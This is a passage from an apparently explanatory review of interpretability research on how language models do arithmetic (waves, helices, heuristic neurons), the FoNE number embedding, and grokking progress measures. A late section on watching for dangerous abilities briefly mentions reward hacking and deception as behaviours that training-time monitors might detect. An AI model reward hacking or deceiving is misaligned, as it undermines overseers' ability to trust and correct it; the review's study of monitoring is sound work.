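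Zhou and colleagues also found waves in two models without extra training, GPT-J and Phi-2, when given four worked examples. Their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% and 73% of cases, respectively. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not inspect, the figure was 100%. These error patterns are much weaker evidence than the ablations, because any method that handles the last digit separately could produce them, including school-style column addition with a carrying mistake.

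### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. Without extra training, GPT-J correctly added 80.5% of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They proposed that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which moves steadily along a line while turning around several circles:

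B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

representation of a = C B(a)

B(a) contains nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. For each layer of the model, the researchers fitted a matrix C that converts these nine values into the thousands that the model uses.

To test whether the helix captured what the model relies on, the researchers ran the model on a sum with one number changed, so that it favoured a different answer. They then replaced the changed number's representation with the helix for the original number and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. In GPT-J, at the layer where each method worked best, the helix raised the logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation of the original number, 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. The circles without the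 line raised it by 6.83, so they accounted for most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not work.

The general-purpose summary did better than the helix on three other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. This suggests that the models represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

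1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt.

2. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 do most of the work of combining them into a helix for a + b.

3. The MLP layers from 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

This seems to contradict the result for GPT-2-XL, where removing fast waves mattered much more in the attention layers. The models differ, and the tests may also have measured different things. In GPT-J, some late attention heads pass on a sum that the MLP layers have already computed, so they would look important for modular addition even though they don't do the addition themselves.

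Kantamneni and Tegmark could not show how the MLP layers combine the helices. They suspected that the layers use the trigonometric identities proposed in the 2023 account, but, like Nanda and colleagues, they did not isolate that step. They treated the appearance of a helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. It is better evidence for a family of methods, because the Pizza algorithm also turns the circles for two numbers into a circle for their sum. The two algorithms differ in how they combine the circles, the step that nobody has isolated in these models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models use. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B than for the other two models.

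*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) has since identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use waves to compute the sum of two numbers. It reports that the model also uses base-10 addition for questions about cyclic concepts, such as months. This is surprising, because a question about months would seem to suit a clock with 12 positions. Altering these features changed the model's answers, but only when the intervention was strong. The researchers suggest that the features alone may not fully override what later layers do.

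Waves also appear in some models that multiply. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning with one trained while the written steps of the calculation are gradually removed. The digits form no obvious pattern in the fine-tuned model. In the other model, they are at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon, odd digits on the other, and each digit opposite the one that differs from it by 5.

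### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the same models and concluded that the models use no single algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance on each operation.

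Most of these neurons followed simple rules. On the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a particular remainder after division by some number. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the model's answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a memorised table.

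They tested this by disabling all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and usually fell less on other problems. They also predicted which neurons should matter for a particular problem from its numbers alone. Disabling those neurons reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules.

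In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced computations inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported something similar. According to a blog review of the paper, the model added with learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One feature responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

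These findings conflict with the helix less than they first appear to. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with period 2. All numbers ending in 6 share one position on a circle with period 10, so a lookup feature could read its inputs from that circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics rely on waves, but consider the wave account partial. Kantamneni and Tegmark mostly describe how a model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition shows that both kinds of description can also apply to a toy network.

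Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons in a language model together carry out a systematic method for arithmetic. The modular-addition network followed one formula closely and got almost every sum right. The language models made mistakes on small sums, and some neurons did not respond to problems that fitted the neuron's own rule. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, but that these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer. This looks more like a collection of imperfect rules than an exact calculation.

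The result from the small network carries over to language models in part. Several language models represent numbers with waves and depend on them for addition, but researchers have not shown that the models do the same calculation as the small network. Most of the evidence also comes from numbers that fit in a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model that splits numbers into digits, such as Google's Gemma 2, must need extra steps.

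The 2023 account helped this research mainly by supplying a hypothesis. Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the Clock, and Zhou and colleagues presented their result as an extension to sums that do not wrap around. Anyone could have found the waves by taking a Fourier transform of the number embeddings, but the modular-addition work gave researchers a reason to try it and suggested what the waves might be for.

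### Building the waves into a model

The discovery of waves in language models led to a proposal for a better way to give them numbers. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, replaced the usual number tokens with a Fourier number embedding, which encodes each digit as a position on a circle:

φ(x, T) = ( cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T) ) for T = 10, 100, 1,000 and so on

The number 18 sits 8 tenths of a turn around the first circle and 18 hundredths of a turn around the second. A whole number takes up one token, with two entries for each digit. To read an answer, the method compares each pair of entries in the model's final output with the positions of the digits 0 to 9 and picks the best match.

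The researchers trained small transformers from random weights on arithmetic problems. The table compares the method's accuracy, in percent, with that of three other ways of encoding numbers. xVal uses one token, scaled by the number's value.

| Encoding | Addition of decimals | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| One token per digit | 99.9 | 99.7 | 81.2 |
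| Llama 3.2's usual tokens | 97.9 | 91.7 | 8.1 |
| xVal | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0 |

FoNE was only slightly more accurate at addition and subtraction than an encoding with one token per digit, but it learned from far fewer examples. It reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition with 6,400 examples, whereas the usual encodings needed 409,600. Training was also two to four times as fast because the sequences were shorter. Zhou and colleagues reported that a model using FoNE with 38 million parameters beat a fine-tuned Llama model with a billion.

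FoNE copies only part of what language models learn. Adding circles with periods of 2 and 5, which are prominent in pre-trained models, made almost no difference to accuracy. Using a base period of 5 instead of 10 reduced accuracy on decimal addition to 1.5%, because digits such as 2 and 7 then have the same position. Accuracy depended on having a separate circle for each decimal place, which a designer could have derived from the way people write numbers. The circles themselves also helped. When the researchers entered the digits as plain values, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7], the model reached 99.3% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after six.

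Zhou and colleagues say they were inspired by the 2024 finding about pre-trained models, which four of the five authors had made themselves. They cite Nanda and colleagues only as related work. They also cite earlier research in which encoding coordinates as waves had improved models of images, so designers could have reached the same idea another way. The modular-addition result therefore contributed to FoNE indirectly and was probably not essential.

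FoNE's practical value for large language models is less certain. The researchers left its use in pretrained models to future work, and they acknowledge that a model can often write code instead of doing arithmetic itself. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) considers FoNE unsuitable as a general encoding for numbers. It grants that FoNE makes addition simple, since adding two numbers adds their angles on every circle, but multiplication has no such shortcut. Later researchers have nevertheless used similar encodings. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) connects one to a language model, with circles for periods from a thousandth to a trillion and separate features for a number's sign and approximate size.

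### Progress measures outside arithmetic

Restricted and excluded loss depend on knowing the waves, so researchers who wanted to study grokking on other tasks had to find different measures. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, proposed three that require no knowledge of what a network has learned:

- Activation sparsity is the share of a layer's outputs that fall below a threshold. It levelled off just before the network generalised.

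- Absolute weight entropy is −Σ |w| ln |w| over the weights w in a layer. It dropped sharply as the network generalised.

- Approximate local circuit complexity measures how much the output probabilities change after the researcher sets a random 10% of the weights to zero. It also fell with generalisation.

The main test used a network with three layers that learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. As in *Omnigrok*, Golechha started with enlarged weights to produce grokking. In a second run, Golechha rewarded the network for having larger weights:

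new loss = ordinary loss − δ Σ w²

With δ at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network still generalised late, but its weight norm rose instead of falling. Golechha concluded that the norm does not cause grokking, but the experiment shows only that grokking can happen without a falling norm, as Kumar and colleagues had found on modular addition. The norm can still have an effect, since the interventions in *Omnigrok* had changed the delay by changing the norm.

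The three measures are much easier to compute than excluded loss, but less informative. Golechha compared their curves with accuracy by eye and did not set a threshold or count false alarms. The experiments included no networks that never generalised, so they cannot show whether the same changes would happen without generalisation. The entropy formula treats weights as if they were probabilities, so its value can change when all the weights grow or shrink together. The only other dataset was a collection of film reviews, and Golechha described the results on it as limited. "Real-world" here means familiar images and text, not large models.

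*Two Speeds of Learning* describes another general measure, local complexity, which is how densely a network divides its input space into regions where it behaves linearly. It falls, rises and falls again across many examples of grokking, but it needs tuning for each architecture and works only with certain kinds of neuron. Researchers have started to use some of these general measures as standard comparisons. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which looks for signs that a network will lose its ability to generalise after gaining it, uses all three of Golechha's measures.

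The local learning coefficient comes from a mathematical field called singular learning theory. It describes how quickly the volume of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. A lower value indicates a simpler solution. Hoogland and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout the training of their two-layer language model and used its turning points to divide training into stages. Induction heads formed during one of these stages.

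Hoogland and colleagues did not need to know about induction heads in advance to use the method, so it could in principle show when a model acquires an ability nobody has studied. But the coefficient indicates only that something about the solution has changed, and they still had to examine the model's heads and outputs to find out what. A turning point is also visible only after the curve has turned. Their model was also very small.

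Language models may also acquire some abilities without a hidden phase like the one in grokking. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint they found with good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and those that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. However, a sudden change could have happened before step 23,000, while the model was still learning to do arithmetic.

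### Watching for dangerous abilities

The original papers on both findings presented this research as a step towards anticipating dangerous behaviour. Nanda and colleagues cited a 2022 result that making a model as little as 30% larger could lead to reward hacking. They offered their own measures as a proof of concept.

To use either finding directly for safety, a developer would have to track a circuit-based measure during training and be ready to act on it, perhaps by pausing the run or testing the model more thoroughly. The prefix-matching score would be easy to track, but it detects a form of copying that is harmless in itself and appears early in the training of nearly every transformer, so a safety team would learn very little from knowing exactly when it appeared.

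Restricted and excluded loss are even harder to apply, because nobody knows of anything like key frequencies for reward hacking or deception. Researchers would probably first need a model that already behaved badly. They could then look for the mechanism, build a measure from it and use that measure on later models. This would come too late for the first model but might give useful warning about later ones if the mechanism formed in a similar way. The toy networks give some reason to doubt that it would, since each one learned its own key frequencies, and small changes in design could lead to a different algorithm.

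Readers cannot tell from research papers whether developers already track such scores privately, because companies do not have to publish everything they monitor. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety application that Google DeepMind highlighted in 2025, did not require knowing how any circuit works.

### Training researchers and testing tools

The evidence of indirect benefits is clearer. Both findings are now used in teaching. The Transformer Circuits Thread offers exercises on building induction heads by hand, and Tim Kolber's 2025 slides on grokking, from Heidelberg University, include the modular-addition paper as one of two main readings. *Model multitasking*, a LessWrong post, replicates the paper's experiment, recommends it as an introduction to the field and goes on to train a transformer on two tasks at once. A small network that trains quickly and has a known solution is well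 suited to teaching. Some people who learn from it may later work on safety, but it is hard to say how many would have done so anyway.

The two circuits also serve as test cases for new methods, because researchers can check a method's output against an answer they already have. Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing and path patching on induction heads, and Wang and Murfet did the same with their method for reweighting training data. Wu and colleagues tested compact proofs on networks related to the modular-addition one. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* uses restricted and excluded loss as a standard of comparison in four training runs.

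Such tests can also show where an explanation falls short, as causal scrubbing did for the simple account of induction heads. They have improved how researchers check their claims, and could help with safety if the same methods work on larger models. Success on a small, well-understood circuit is only weak evidence that they will, because researchers chose these circuits partly for being unusually easy to analyse.
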